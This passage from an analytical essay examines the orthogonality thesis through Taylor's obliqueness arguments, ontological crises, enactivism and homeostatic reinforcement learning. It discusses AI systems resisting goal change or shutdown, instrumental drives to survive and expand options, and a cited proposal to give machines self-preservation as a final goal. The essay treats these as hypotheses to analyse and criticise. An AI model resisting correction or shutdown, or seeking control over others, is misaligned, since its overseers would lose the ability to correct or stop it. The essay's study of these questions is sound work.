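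Another possibility is that a sense of relevance learned from people works best for human purposes. This would put a machine with alien goals at a disadvantage, and it is the most promising way to develop Heylighen's argument. But people regularly use their ordinary sense of relevance to pursue peculiar goals. Someone hired to make paperclips would know that the price of steel matters and the colour of the factory door does not, even if the employer were an alien. A critic can reply that this person still has human values, which shaped what seemed relevant to them long before the job began. AlphaZero learned what to ignore without such values, but only in board games.

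## Whether an agent's goals stay fixed while its understanding changes

AlphaZero's objective never changed during training, because the rules of chess fix what counts as a win. But an agent that learns about the real world may find that its understanding of the world was mistaken, including the concepts it used to define its goal. Some critics of the orthogonality thesis conclude that an agent can't become much more intelligent without its goals changing.

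### Neither fixed nor converging

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this case in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. Strong orthogonality, as she understands it, divides a mind into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay fixed. The opposite extreme, which she calls the diagonality thesis, is that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She took the image of a diagonal from the philosopher Nick Land but worded the thesis herself.

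Taylor rejects both views. She thinks agents' values shift as they become more intelligent, but different agents don't all end up with the same values. Something like a paperclip maximizer seems possible and coherent to her, which counts against convergence. She also thinks minds contain components that are partly belief and partly value, with no neat way to separate the two. She gives human brains as an everyday example, since people form many of their values through language, and what they say they value changes as they learn and reflect. They can even switch between calling selfishness and calling altruism their final goal while behaving much as before.

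It is hard to say how far values depend on intelligence. Taylor guesses intuitively that the two are three degrees apart, which is nearly diagonal, but she admits that she doesn't know what question she is answering with this number. One of her readers guessed 60 degrees and argued that weak orthogonality holds regardless, because some path of learning should lead an arbitrarily intelligent agent to any coherent goal that fits reality. Taylor argues mainly against the strong form.

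She interprets strong orthogonality partly as the claim that the shortest program for an intelligent agent with a certain goal should be about as long as a program for the intelligence plus a description of the goal. But the description of a goal can sometimes reuse concepts that the mind needs anyway. A mind that thinks in algebra can describe algebraic elegance very briefly, so a program for that mind with that goal is shorter than the two would be separately. This is a good reason to expect some combinations more often than others. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's version of strong orthogonality, because an agent hired to pursue algebraic elegance would benefit from the same short description.

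### Circular preferences and the money pump

Taylor's first main argument starts from the standard theory of rational choice, in which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. In a complex world, doing this exactly takes far more computation than any real agent has. Less intelligent agents therefore tend to have inconsistent beliefs and preferences, while highly intelligent agents come closer to the ideal. If so, the kind of values an agent has depends partly on how intelligent it is.

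An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money through trades it willingly accepts. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each improvement. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A and a penny, then B for C and a penny, then A for B and a penny. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with A again, three pennies poorer. After 1,000 rounds it has lost $30. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump.

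No utility function can represent these preferences, since A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The preferences can harm the agent even if no one swindles it. If A, B and C are sites for its factory, it will keep moving the factory. It could avoid this by refusing the third move, but then it would not be acting on its preference for A over B.

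This preference structure clearly limits an agent's power, but the limit applies to the form of the preferences, not their content. A paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer each rank outcomes by a single number, so nobody can pump money out of either in this way. Taylor's argument is therefore a good argument against the idea that intelligence has no bearing on an agent's values, but it gives no reason to expect an intelligent agent to want one thing over another. Finding out how consistent the preferences of actual language models are requires experiments.

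Consistency may not be the only restriction on an agent's goals. Anton Geraschenko raised circular preferences in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal* (2016), a comment on Arbital's article. He argued that if defenders of the thesis exclude these preferences from "goal space", they will very likely have to exclude other goals too once an agent understands things like symmetry. He expected that someone could prove theorems showing that high cognitive power restricts an agent's goals, and he wanted researchers to narrow down the space.

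Yudkowsky accepted that the argument from the number of possible minds would also support circular preferences, but replied that stronger arguments for the thesis don't have this defect. The first he mentioned was reflective stability. Arbital illustrates it with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses the pill because he expects it would lead to murders, which he now opposes. A paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse to become a benevolent machine, because that would lead to fewer paperclips.

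The argument that an agent will preserve its goals depends on the agent judging the future by its present values. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes agents that do this from "hedonistic" agents, which score future events by whatever utility function they will have at the time. A hedonistic agent could gain by adopting a goal that is easier to satisfy. So an agent that can change its goals won't automatically keep them, but a designer can aim to build one that does.

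Geraschenko replied that the Gandhi argument shows only that agents will try to keep their preferences, not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. An agent that succeeded in keeping circular preferences would also keep the weakness they cause. His logic is right, but he didn't identify a restriction that would rule out maximizing paperclips. His objection therefore shows that fewer goals are possible than it might seem, but it doesn't exclude any of the standard examples.

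### Exchanging beliefs for values

Taylor also argues that beliefs and values are to some extent interchangeable. For example, one agent deciding whether to take an umbrella thinks the chance of rain is 1/2. Having an umbrella is worth 8 to it in rain and 4 in dry weather, while having none is worth 0 in rain and 10 in dry weather. A second agent thinks the chance of rain is 2/3 but values every outcome in rain half as much as the first does.

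| | Chance of rain | Umbrella (rain, dry) | No umbrella (rain, dry) | Expected value with umbrella | Expected value without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1/2 | 8, 4 | 0, 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Second agent | 2/3 | 4, 4 | 0, 10 | 4 | 3.33 |

Both agents take the umbrella. They would agree about any choice of this type, because a choice depends only on the probability of each outcome multiplied by its value, and the second agent's products are all two-thirds of the first's. With larger adjustments of this kind, one could describe all agents as having the same utility function and differing only in their beliefs about what would satisfy it.

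Taylor infers that strong orthogonality is unlikely to hold for values. Intelligence affects what an agent believes, so if beliefs can substitute for values, it would be odd for values alone to be independent of intelligence. She points out that Yudkowsky's own thought experiment about the aliens relies on the same substitution, replacing a strange desire with a strange belief. Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one about consistency.

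The arithmetic is correct, but it may show only that an observer can't work out an agent's beliefs and values from its choices. The two agents could still differ internally, each with one component for its beliefs and another for its values. Learning can reveal the difference. If both agents see the same dark cloud and revise their probabilities for that day in the standard way, their choices still match. But suppose they watch the weather for years, rain falls on half the days, and both come to believe that the chance of rain is 1/2. The first agent still takes its umbrella, by 6 to 5. The second, if its values haven't changed, now leaves its umbrella at home, by 5 to 4.

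The two descriptions stay equivalent only if the second agent keeps expecting rain on two days out of three, whatever its records show. That would make it a poor forecaster, and forecasting is part of intelligence in Bostrom's sense. So a belief about a question that evidence can settle is different from a value. Taylor's argument is stronger for questions that evidence and reasoning never settle.

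She takes her model of such questions from logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The algorithm runs a betting market in which the traders are computer programs, and it uses the market prices as its probabilities. A theorem prover gradually settles the bets. But the axioms neither prove nor refute some statements, which are called undecidable. The prices of these statements can converge to many different values, depending on how the market started.

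Beliefs about undecidable statements therefore resemble values, because reasoning doesn't force everyone to the same answer. But these beliefs still change, both because their prices have to fit with other prices, which change as the theorem prover runs, and because it is hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable. Taylor imagines adding symbols for the utility of different outcomes to such a system. Its judgments about those symbols would become more consistent over time without necessarily converging with another system's, a pattern she calls oblique.

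One of Taylor's readers objected that strong orthogonality already allows for this, because a goal is itself partly intractable if the best way to achieve it depends on an undecidable statement. Taylor replied that she was arguing against diagonality as well as strong orthogonality, which is true but doesn't address the point about tractability.

Revising an estimate is also different from changing a goal. The agent in Christiano's envelope example will change its plans when it reads the letter, but its goal stays the same. If a utility symbol stands for a definite quantity, the algorithm is only improving its estimate of that quantity. Taylor's argument works where the symbol has no definite meaning until the market settles. In that case the agent had no complete goal to preserve, and reasoning helped to create one.

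### What "paperclip" means in fundamental physics

Taylor's second main argument is that agents state their goals in an ontology (the things and categories they use to describe the world), and that more intelligent agents tend to replace their ontologies with more accurate ones.

Suppose a paperclip maximizer begins with ordinary office knowledge. It models the world as a list of objects, some labelled "paperclip", and its utility is the number of objects with that label. It then learns physics, and its most accurate model now describes the world as quantum fields, with no entry for paperclips. The old utility function takes a list of labelled objects as input, so it can't score a state of the fields until the agent has some way to convert that state into such a list.

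Redescribing the clips on anyone's desk seems easy enough. A steel paperclip weighs about a gram, so the agent could look for roughly 10^22 iron atoms in the shape of a bent wire, and then describe the atoms as patterns in the fields. Arrangements the agent had never considered are harder. If only the shape matters, a clip that is a tenth as long, wide and thick uses a thousandth of the steel, so one gram makes 1,000 clips. Another tenfold reduction in each dimension makes a million. But if a paperclip must also be able to hold ten sheets of ordinary paper, these miniature clips don't count. Every clip in the office met both definitions, so the agent never had to choose between them. Geraschenko suggested that the agent might also interpret the definition loosely once it learned that static electricity can hold papers together.

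Taylor concludes that an agent's utility function will vary with its intelligence because its ontology does. She says paperclips seem most relevant to minds of around human intelligence and become a less natural category for minds beyond that level.

A defender of strong orthogonality can reply that an agent paid to make paperclips has the same problem, so the difficulty is part of the goal. But the hired agent can try to find out which objects the aliens will pay for, and that question has an answer. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can consult only its own earlier thinking, which may not contain an answer. Reflective stability doesn't solve this problem, because an agent determined to keep its goal may still not know which of two translations would count as keeping it.

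Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes what could happen to an agent that cannot revise its ontology. Its example is a version of AIXI that wants as much diamond as possible and considers only universes made of indivisible atoms, as physicists pictured atoms before discovering the nucleus. For this agent, diamond is carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. When the agent sees the evidence for nuclear and quantum physics, the simplest explanation it can consider is that a gigantic computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what appears on the agent's webcam. The agent will then try to maximize the diamond in the universe outside this supposed computer.

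An outsider could say that this agent gives zero probability to any universe containing quarks, or equally well that it believes in quarks but considers all universes containing them equally good. The agent would behave the same either way, so this is another case where beliefs and values are interchangeable.

When Geraschenko asked whether an agent could have the goal of maximizing phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials released, Yudkowsky referred him to the diamond example. Yudkowsky didn't think the answer was different for phlogiston than for paperclips. Gillis makes a stronger claim in *The Orthogonality Thesis Ontological Crises*, arguing that some utility functions don't map coherently onto the physics of our universe and that minds with such functions wouldn't process information in a meaningful way. The diamond example suggests otherwise, because the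 agent can still accurately predict what its webcam will show, even though its plans concern a universe that probably doesn't exist. It would be intelligent in only one sense and useless at achieving its goal, unlike a paperclip maximizer that can still recognize a paperclip.

The best reason to expect that an agent's goals can stay fixed while its understanding changes is that realistic agents would describe the world at several levels. Arbital gives the example of an aeroplane, which an engineer thinks about as wings when studying lift and as atoms when studying the chemistry of its materials. The engineer can learn about quarks and still use the category of wings. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* rejects the assumption that a rational agent's utility function must apply to complete physical configurations of the universe. If an agent can value ordinary events, such as a paperclip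 coming off a production line, then new physics need not change what it values. As of Arbital's article, however, nobody had worked out how to do probability theory with descriptions at several levels, even given unlimited computing power.

A commenter on the same article thought the whole problem came from writing goals by hand. If an agent learned what a diamond was from experience, they argued, it could use the same method to learn what a diamond is under its new theory. This seems a fair reply for typical diamonds, but it doesn't settle the unusual ones. An agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same chemical bonds, counts as carbon.

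### De Blanc's method for translating goals

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposes a procedure for translating a goal from an old ontology to a new one. It treats an ontology as a model with a finite number of hidden states. Each action has some probability of moving the world from one state to another, and the current state determines how likely the agent is to make each observation.

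De Blanc's procedure looks for a map that assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old states. If a new state corresponds to one old state with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, its utility is 0.7 times the first state's utility plus 0.3 times the second's. The procedure also looks for a map from old states to new ones, and chooses the pair of maps that best lets each model simulate the other. To test a pair, De Blanc translates a new state into the old model, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, translates the prediction back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. He runs the same test in reverse and adds similar terms for observations. The best pair has the smallest total error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

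His example is an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five locations. A search for the best maps found several local optima, and the best of ten runs matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one. The translated goal gave a utility of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everywhere else, as most people would expect.

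The corridor's new middle location had no counterpart among the old ones, so the procedure matched it to the old second location with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the second location, it would now consider the middle one about half as good, although nothing in its old goal implied this.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. He considered avoiding the problem by defining goals in terms of sensory data, as AIXI does, but thought this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, not a signal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) instead defines utility over the model of the environment that an agent learns, so that the agent gains nothing by fooling its own senses.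 This approach requires the designer to make some assumptions about the environment in advance.

Taylor's objection is more basic. Ideally the old ontology would be a less detailed version of the new one, so that every old concept had an exact counterpart. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) precisely defines one such case, in which a linear function recovers all the old features from the new ones. If an agent used to count paperclips and now counts steel and plastic ones separately, it can add the two numbers and lose nothing. Changes in physics have not been so tidy. Relativity does not contain Newtonian mechanics as an exact part, so some of the old concepts have to be distorted to fit. One could measure the distortion and choose the translation that minimizes it, as de Blanc does. Taylor replies that the choice of measure then looks like a preference,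 which rationality does not dictate.

This seems right, and Yudkowsky's side concedes something similar. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* says that when a valued thing X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default value Y as they valued X. Someone who valued warmth for its own sake should keep valuing it after learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles. But the article offers this as a norm, not a prediction. A confused agent could become consistent either by valuing moving particles or by ceasing to value warmth, and a desire for consistency doesn't determine which.

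How much this matters depends on the goal. The choice between definitions could change a paperclip maximizer's output by a factor of a million, but either way it would still turn steel into small bent wires. Translation also takes some effort, which would put the agent at a disadvantage against any competitors that didn't need to translate. One of Taylor's readers said that her failure to find a satisfactory method is very weak evidence that none exists, and Taylor says she would change her mind if somebody found one.

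### Symmetries that change what people value

Taylor's third main argument is that thinking also changes values more directly. When people reflect on what they care about, they notice that two things they had treated differently are alike, or that one judgment commits them to another, and they adjust their values. One of her examples is the belief that personal identity depends on having the same atoms. Nothing distinguishes two carbon atoms of the same type in the same state, so a person who wants to keep their original atoms is trying to tell identical arrangements apart.

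Another of her examples is aversion to risk. Suppose someone would turn down a coin toss that wins $110 or loses $100, however rich they were, and only because money is worth less to them the more they have. A dollar must then lose at least an eleventh of its value to them every time their wealth grows by $210. After 100 such increases, totaling $21,000, a dollar would be worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was. Few people would accept that about themselves. Anyone who rejects it has to change either their attitude to the bet or their explanation of it.

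Taylor says it is hard to see such changes as new information applied to constant values, but some of them do look like that. A person who refuses small bets may just be following a bad rule for getting what they want. Taylor also observes that people who have thought more about these questions are more likely to accept the unintuitive answers. This pattern could instead arise because the people who spend years on these questions are an unusual group and tend to read one another.

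The argument has little force against a paperclip maximizer, because its utility function already treats all paperclips alike and so has no hidden asymmetry to discover. Even an asymmetrical goal can be consistent, as in Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He could understand that Tuesdays resemble other days, but this would give him no reason to change unless he had some further desire, such as a wish for his preferences to be principled. Most people have that wish, along with many half-formed values that conflict. A mind that started with a similar mixture would have to resolve the conflicts, and would probably find more of them as its understanding grew.

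## The claim that thinking requires a need to stay alive

The agents in the previous section all valued something before their understanding changed, but enactivists ask how anything comes to have values. Enactivism is the view that cognition is how a self-maintaining body makes sense of its surroundings. Its supporters trace values to the work living things do to stay alive. If they are right, a machine that wanted only paperclips would lack the need to stay alive that every real mind has.

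### How a cell comes to have something at stake

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined living things by autopoiesis, the process by which a system keeps producing its own parts. *Enaction-Based Artificial Intelligence* (De Loor, Manac'h and Tisseau, 2009) illustrates this with a very simple cell, a membrane with a catalyst trapped inside. Raw material can pass through the membrane, and the catalyst turns it into new pieces of membrane, which fill any holes through which the catalyst could escape.

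Real cells do this with many more parts. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes how a cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats, which fold and assemble correctly only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. The cell controls that composition by moving substances through its membrane, which is made of the same kinds of proteins and fats, so the cell makes the parts it needs to keep making itself.

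This process can fail. Unlike a rock, which doesn't have to do anything to remain a rock, a cell that runs out of food stops replacing its parts and dies. Enactivists call such an existence precarious. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whose work they draw on, thought this predicament also gives living things a kind of freedom, because their survival depends partly on what they do.

For a precarious system, some differences in its surroundings matter more than others. Sugar, for example, is food to a bacterium that lives on it. When a swimming bacterium senses that food is getting scarcer or poison more concentrated, it changes direction until conditions improve. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo and other enactivists call this sense-making, because the organism's need to keep itself going gives its surroundings meaning.

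Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch applied these ideas to the mind in the early 1990s. On their view, human thought is a much more elaborate form of what the bacterium does. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen suggests how this elaboration happened. An animal whose sense of taste makes it spit out bitter, poisonous berries avoids a mistake that natural selection would otherwise have eliminated by killing the animal. Evolution added many more substitutes for selection, including pain, fear and curiosity. Humans eventually became able to imagine distant outcomes and choose among them.

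### One argument and two conclusions

These ideas suggest an argument in four steps:

1. To think about the real world, an agent has to pick out what matters in it.
2. Things matter only relative to a norm, a standard that makes some outcomes better than others.
3. An agent has a norm of its own only if its existence depends on what it does and can come to an end.
4. Every real thinker therefore has its own survival as its most basic end.

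Some writers conclude that machines with no need to stay alive have no goals of their own. Jaeger argues that a computer program always acts on behalf of someone else, because people supply its instructions, data and objectives. He includes large language models, since their developers train them to continue text even if nobody tells them what to write about. Heylighen calls language models allopoietic, meaning they produce something other than themselves, and "allotelic", meaning their goals come from their users. A data centre needs electricity and cooling, but its staff take care of both. If the power failed, he says, the AI would stop without doing anything to restore it.

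Others conclude that any truly general intelligence would have survival among its final goals. The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio come close to this view in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They object that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open whose goals these are. They think that in an unpredictable world an intelligent agent should have self-preservation as a goal of its own, above its other goals. They recommend this to designers, but someone who accepts the four-step argument would have to make it a requirement.

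The two conclusions are compatible. If real thinking requires a need to stay alive, a machine without that need isn't really thinking, and a machine that really thinks has it. But the conclusions lead to opposite expectations about how a highly capable AI would behave, for example if its operators decided to switch it off. An AI with no goals of its own would have no objection of its own, while an AI with survival as a final goal would have a reason to resist even when its work was finished.

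Heylighen thinks the desire to dominate comes from competition for resources, which shaped animals but not AI systems. Developers and users select AI systems for usefulness, so he expects them to be submissive and to flatter people too much. Jaeger considers a general AI that escapes human control extremely unlikely, but he predicts that if anyone does create general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory. By his own argument, that creature would have its own goals, above all staying alive, so his reassurance applies only to machines that lack general intelligence as he defines it.

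The reassurance is also incomplete for today's machines. As the first section explained, an agent can have a reason to survive without valuing survival, because it can usually do more for its goal if it keeps running. An AI with a month to finish a job has this reason whether it or its user chose the job. Heylighen replies that such broad instrumental goals would be impossible to compute, but that reply has the weaknesses already discussed.

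Those who want machines to have bodily needs are more hopeful about where these needs would lead. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes an agent whose need to maintain itself drives it to preserve and expand its future options. Around other agents, it has to model how they might limit or enlarge those options, and the paper presents this as a route to cooperation and care. But people who worry about instrumental convergence also have in mind an agent that keeps trying to expand its options, and such an agent might learn to control its neighbours rather than help them.

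### What would follow for the orthogonality thesis

If every general intelligence had survival among its final goals, weak orthogonality would be false for the standard paperclip maximizer, whose only final goal is to make paperclips. This exception would be small, because the argument would still allow a machine whose two final goals were to survive and to make as many paperclips as possible. People share the same basic needs and still devote their lives to very different things, including stamp collecting.

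Living things don't always put survival first either, and Jaeger accepts that there are exceptions. Some organisms sacrifice themselves for their offspring or other relatives, and some people kill themselves despite a strong instinct to stay alive. If a living thing can give up its life for something else, a machine with a survival drive could presumably do the same for paperclips. The two-goal machine might differ from Bostrom's only in being less willing to turn its own parts into paperclips at the end.

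The argument could be more of a problem for strong orthogonality. Yudkowsky and Soares imagined taking a man who sells titanium cubes to feed his family and connecting his calculations directly to the goal of making cubes. An enactivist can reply that the man's hunger and his need to stay alive are part of what makes him able to think, so an interest in cubes can't simply replace them. A machine with the goal of making cubes would then need a survival drive as well, and its designers would have to keep the two from conflicting. Whether that is true depends on whether having a norm requires having a precarious existence.

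The other conclusion, that machines have no goals of their own, barely affects the thesis. A machine that reliably fills warehouses with paperclips has a goal in Armstrong's thin sense, even if an enactivist argues that the goal belongs to the company that built it.

### Whether a norm has to come from staying alive

We can reasonably accept that an agent must pick out what matters, because it can't consider everything, which is the frame problem again. Things also seem to matter only relative to some standard. For example, the price of steel matters to a paperclip manufacturer because it affects how many paperclips the company can make.

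The third step is much weaker than the first two. They show that an agent needs a norm, but the third step requires the norm to be the agent's own, and the argument includes no reason why a norm supplied by someone else wouldn't be enough. A clerk can sort job applications by rules she finds ridiculous and still notice which details matter under those rules. An enactivist can reply that she manages this because she is alive and has many norms of her own. But AlphaZero also learned which features of a chess position matter, and its only norm was a score chosen by its programmers.

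In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) want AI researchers to use more enactivist ideas, but they make a distinction that weakens the argument. They separate whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour from whether its criteria for success come from itself. They find neither in supervised learning, where a system learns from examples that people have labelled. They think reinforcement learning comes closer to enactivism because it evaluates behaviour from the agent's point of view. Yet a designer usually writes the reward function. An agent could therefore monitor its own success at every step by a standard that somebody else supplied, and that may be all it needs to work out what is relevant.

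Living things didn't choose their most basic norms either. Natural selection gave bacteria their tendency to swim towards food. Heylighen himself compares reinforcement learning to natural selection, since both keep what succeeds and discard what fails. He calls training a more efficient form of the same process. If selection over millions of years can give bacteria norms of their own, it isn't obvious why selection during training can't do the same for a machine.

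An enactivist can answer that what counts is how the system works now, regardless of its history. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all keep returning to a stable state, but that the norms involved have different origins. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C because someone set it to 20, and it isn't harmed if the room gets cold. A cell that fails to regulate itself loses the parts that do the regulating. A trained neural network resembles the thermostat in this respect, because its stored parameters stay the same however good or bad its answers are.

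The need to stay alive is a real difference between organisms and present AI systems, and it may well matter to whether an AI can suffer or has interests. It is harder to see why it should matter to whether an AI can tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. López-Díaz and Gershenson are sympathetic to enactivism, but they say that enactivists don't always specify what internal organization an agent needs to anticipate events and act selectively. They also warn that treating agency as an unexplained property of living things comes close to vitalism, the old belief that living matter has some special ingredient.

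The final step, that every thinker has survival as a final goal, wouldn't follow even if all norms did originate in the need to survive, because the cause of a desire can be different from its object. People like sugar because it helped their ancestors survive, but someone who eats a third slice of cake wants the cake, not survival. Heylighen's own account of taste works this way. An animal that dislikes bitterness will spit out a bitter berry even if it has no concept of death and no goal of avoiding it. An organism could have dozens of drives that generally keep it alive without having survival itself as a goal.

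### Whether Jaeger and Bostrom mean the same thing by intelligence

Jaeger lists seven characteristics of general intelligence. He thinks three of them, reasoning, problem solving and learning, can be at least partly written down as formal procedures. He argues that algorithms can't do the other four, which are using common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguous situations, and finding new ways to represent what one knows.

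Jaeger's test requires an agent to set its own goals, which settles part of the dispute by definition. A machine that planned superbly for a goal its designers had given it would fail the test, but it could still be extremely intelligent in Bostrom's narrower sense. Jaeger's definition may be closer to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, but the choice of definition doesn't change what the machine could do.

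The other three items are harder to dismiss. A planner that lacked common sense, couldn't cope with ambiguity and never found a better way to describe its problem would be a poor planner. Jaeger thinks algorithms can't have these abilities because they are confined to a "small world", in which their data and code define every possible problem in advance. Organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading, and they have to work out what the problem is before they can solve it. He accepts that algorithms beat people at many well-defined tasks, including chess, complicated scheduling and long mathematical proofs. If he is right, they should fail at badly defined ones.

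Current AI agents are difficult to reconcile with this view. Developers now give language-model agents programming jobs that last for hours. Such an agent reads unfamiliar code, works out what a vague request probably means, runs tests, investigates any failures and decides what to try next. It has no metabolism, and nothing happens to it if the project fails. If thinking in Bostrom's sense required a need to stay alive, the agent shouldn't be able to do this work.

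Jaeger could reply that programming is closer to chess than it looks, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. That is a fair point about some jobs, but when someone asks for an app to be made less confusing, much of the work is deciding what to test.

He could also say that the agent borrows its sense of relevance from the people who wrote the text it learned from, made the request and built the computer it runs on. Heylighen similarly distinguishes the *acquired preferences* of language models from the *inherent values* of organisms.

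This is probably correct about language models, but accepting it means giving up the claim that a thinker must itself need to stay alive. At most, some living thing must once have had that need, so that the machine could inherit the results. Heylighen seems happy to accept this. He describes the abilities of language models as remarkable intelligence and denies only that they have drives or feelings. His account therefore supports the claim that machines have no goals of their own, but language models as he describes them are a counterexample to the claim that a real thinker must want to survive. Jaeger avoids the counterexample by denying that these systems are intelligent at all.

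Another enactivist reply concerns what happens when familiar patterns break down. Rafiee and Sutton consider a system that has learned about traffic lights only by watching them. It may predict perfectly that red comes after yellow, but when the light breaks, it doesn't know how to stop the traffic or find the fault. They think an agent needs to act on the world and observe the results to learn this. This is a plausible account of how agents learn, but it doesn't require the agent to be mortal. A programming agent already learns by acting when it changes a line of code and reruns the program.

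### Reward for meeting a need

Another way to test the argument is to build machines that have needs. Man and Damasio proposed robots that would regulate their internal states (homeostasis), as animals regulate their temperature and blood sugar. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, such a robot would sense threats to its existence and would therefore have to develop feelings to guide the behaviour that keeps it going.

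Reinforcement-learning researchers had already developed a mathematical version of homeostatic motivation. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) traces it to psychologist Clark Hull's 1943 theory that animals act to reduce their drives. A drive measures how far the animal's internal state is from its preferred state, or set point. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) defined reward as the fulfilment of physiological needs and proved that, in their model, seeking reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable.

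In the simplest version, the reward for a step is the drive before it minus the drive after it:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an agent's energy has a set point of 100, and a meal raises it from 40 to 60. Its distance from the set point falls from 60 to 40, so the reward is 20. If the agent starts at 100 and eats until it reaches 120, the distance rises from 0 to 20 and the reward is −20. An agent with several needs, such as energy and warmth, has a set point for each, and its drive combines the distances.

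Many researchers square the distance, which makes the same meal more rewarding to a hungrier agent. Going from 40 to 60 then gives a reward of 60² − 40² = 2,000, while going from 80 to 100 gives only 20² − 0² = 400.

Over a whole life, the rewards in the simple version add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. If the set point is 100, an agent that starts at 40, rises to 60, falls to 50 and then reaches 100 earns 20 − 10 + 50 = 60, its initial distance from the set point. No other route could earn it more. Once the agent reaches its set point, it has to keep acting to stay there but can't increase its total reward, whereas a paperclip maximizer can always do better by making another paperclip.

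### Two simulated agents and one supply of food

Yoshida and Man (2025) used this kind of reward in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* to find out when an agent with needs will help another. They based their simplest simulation on experiments in which one capuchin monkey had food and another sat behind a mesh without any. One simulated agent, the Possessor, can either eat or pass food to its Partner, which can't do anything for itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step, and it stays low until the agent gets food. The trial ends when either agent has had low energy for ten steps in a row, or after 2,000 steps.

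The researchers set the Possessor's drive at −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, when its energy was high and at −ln 0.05, or about 3.00, when it was low. They compared four versions of the Possessor, with 20 training runs of each. One had only its own drive and couldn't observe the Partner's energy. Another could observe it but had only its own drive. A third couldn't observe it, but the researchers added half of the Partner's drive to its own. The last could observe the Partner's energy and had the added drive.

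The two versions with only their own drive rarely passed any food, and their trials didn't get longer as training went on. Both versions with the added drive kept the two agents alive for long periods. The one that couldn't see its Partner's energy passed food very often, just in case, while the one that could see it passed food mainly when the Partner needed it.

The reason is the size of the rewards. Suppose the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low. If the Possessor passes the food instead of eating it, its own drive has a 10% chance of rising by 2.94 points, an expected loss of about 0.29. It gets nothing in return unless it has the added drive, in which case it gains half of 2.94, or 1.47, as soon as the Partner eats.

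This is evidence that bodily needs alone don't lead to care for others. The second version of the agent had a need and could detect when its Partner was starving, but it still ate the food. It shared only after the researchers changed what counted as its own need. The result also fits Hume's view that a belief doesn't move anyone to act without a desire, though it comes from a tiny simulated world with two possible actions. Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two larger simulations where agents could move around.

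The reward formula also gives the Possessor little reason to prolong its life. If its energy is high at the start and end of a trial, its own drive contributes a total of zero, whether the trial lasts 20 steps or 2,000. The Possessor loses no reward when a trial ends because the Partner starves, as long as its own energy is high at the time. So an agent that tries to keep a bodily variable near its set point doesn't necessarily want to go on existing.

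### Whether a stored number can be a stake

A defender of the orthogonality thesis can use homeostatic reinforcement learning as an example. The designer chooses the set point, and the learning algorithm works the same way whatever the choice. If the designer replaced a target of 100 units of energy with a target of a million paperclips, the agent would earn reward for getting closer to a million paperclips. In this framework, staying alive is a goal the designer can include or leave out.

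Designers can also combine a bodily need with any other task. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes a reward equal to the task reward minus a penalty, weighted by the designer, for letting internal variables such as energy or temperature leave their safe range. A robot could earn 10 points for making paperclips, lose 4 for running down its battery and still be 6 points ahead. Candia-Rivera hopes the penalty would stop an agent from sacrificing its own stability for success at the task, but a large enough task reward would outweigh any fixed penalty that is simply subtracted from it.

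Enactivists answer that none of these agents has anything at stake, because a stored variable labelled "energy" isn't a need. Jaeger says people can store, erase and reload an algorithm as often as they like without affecting how well it works. In the food-sharing simulation, an agent that starves comes back at the start of the next trial. Heylighen doesn't think a robot body would be enough either, since robots are mostly hard, inert material and need only electricity. Candia-Rivera agrees that artificial systems have only computational stand-ins for concern about their own existence.

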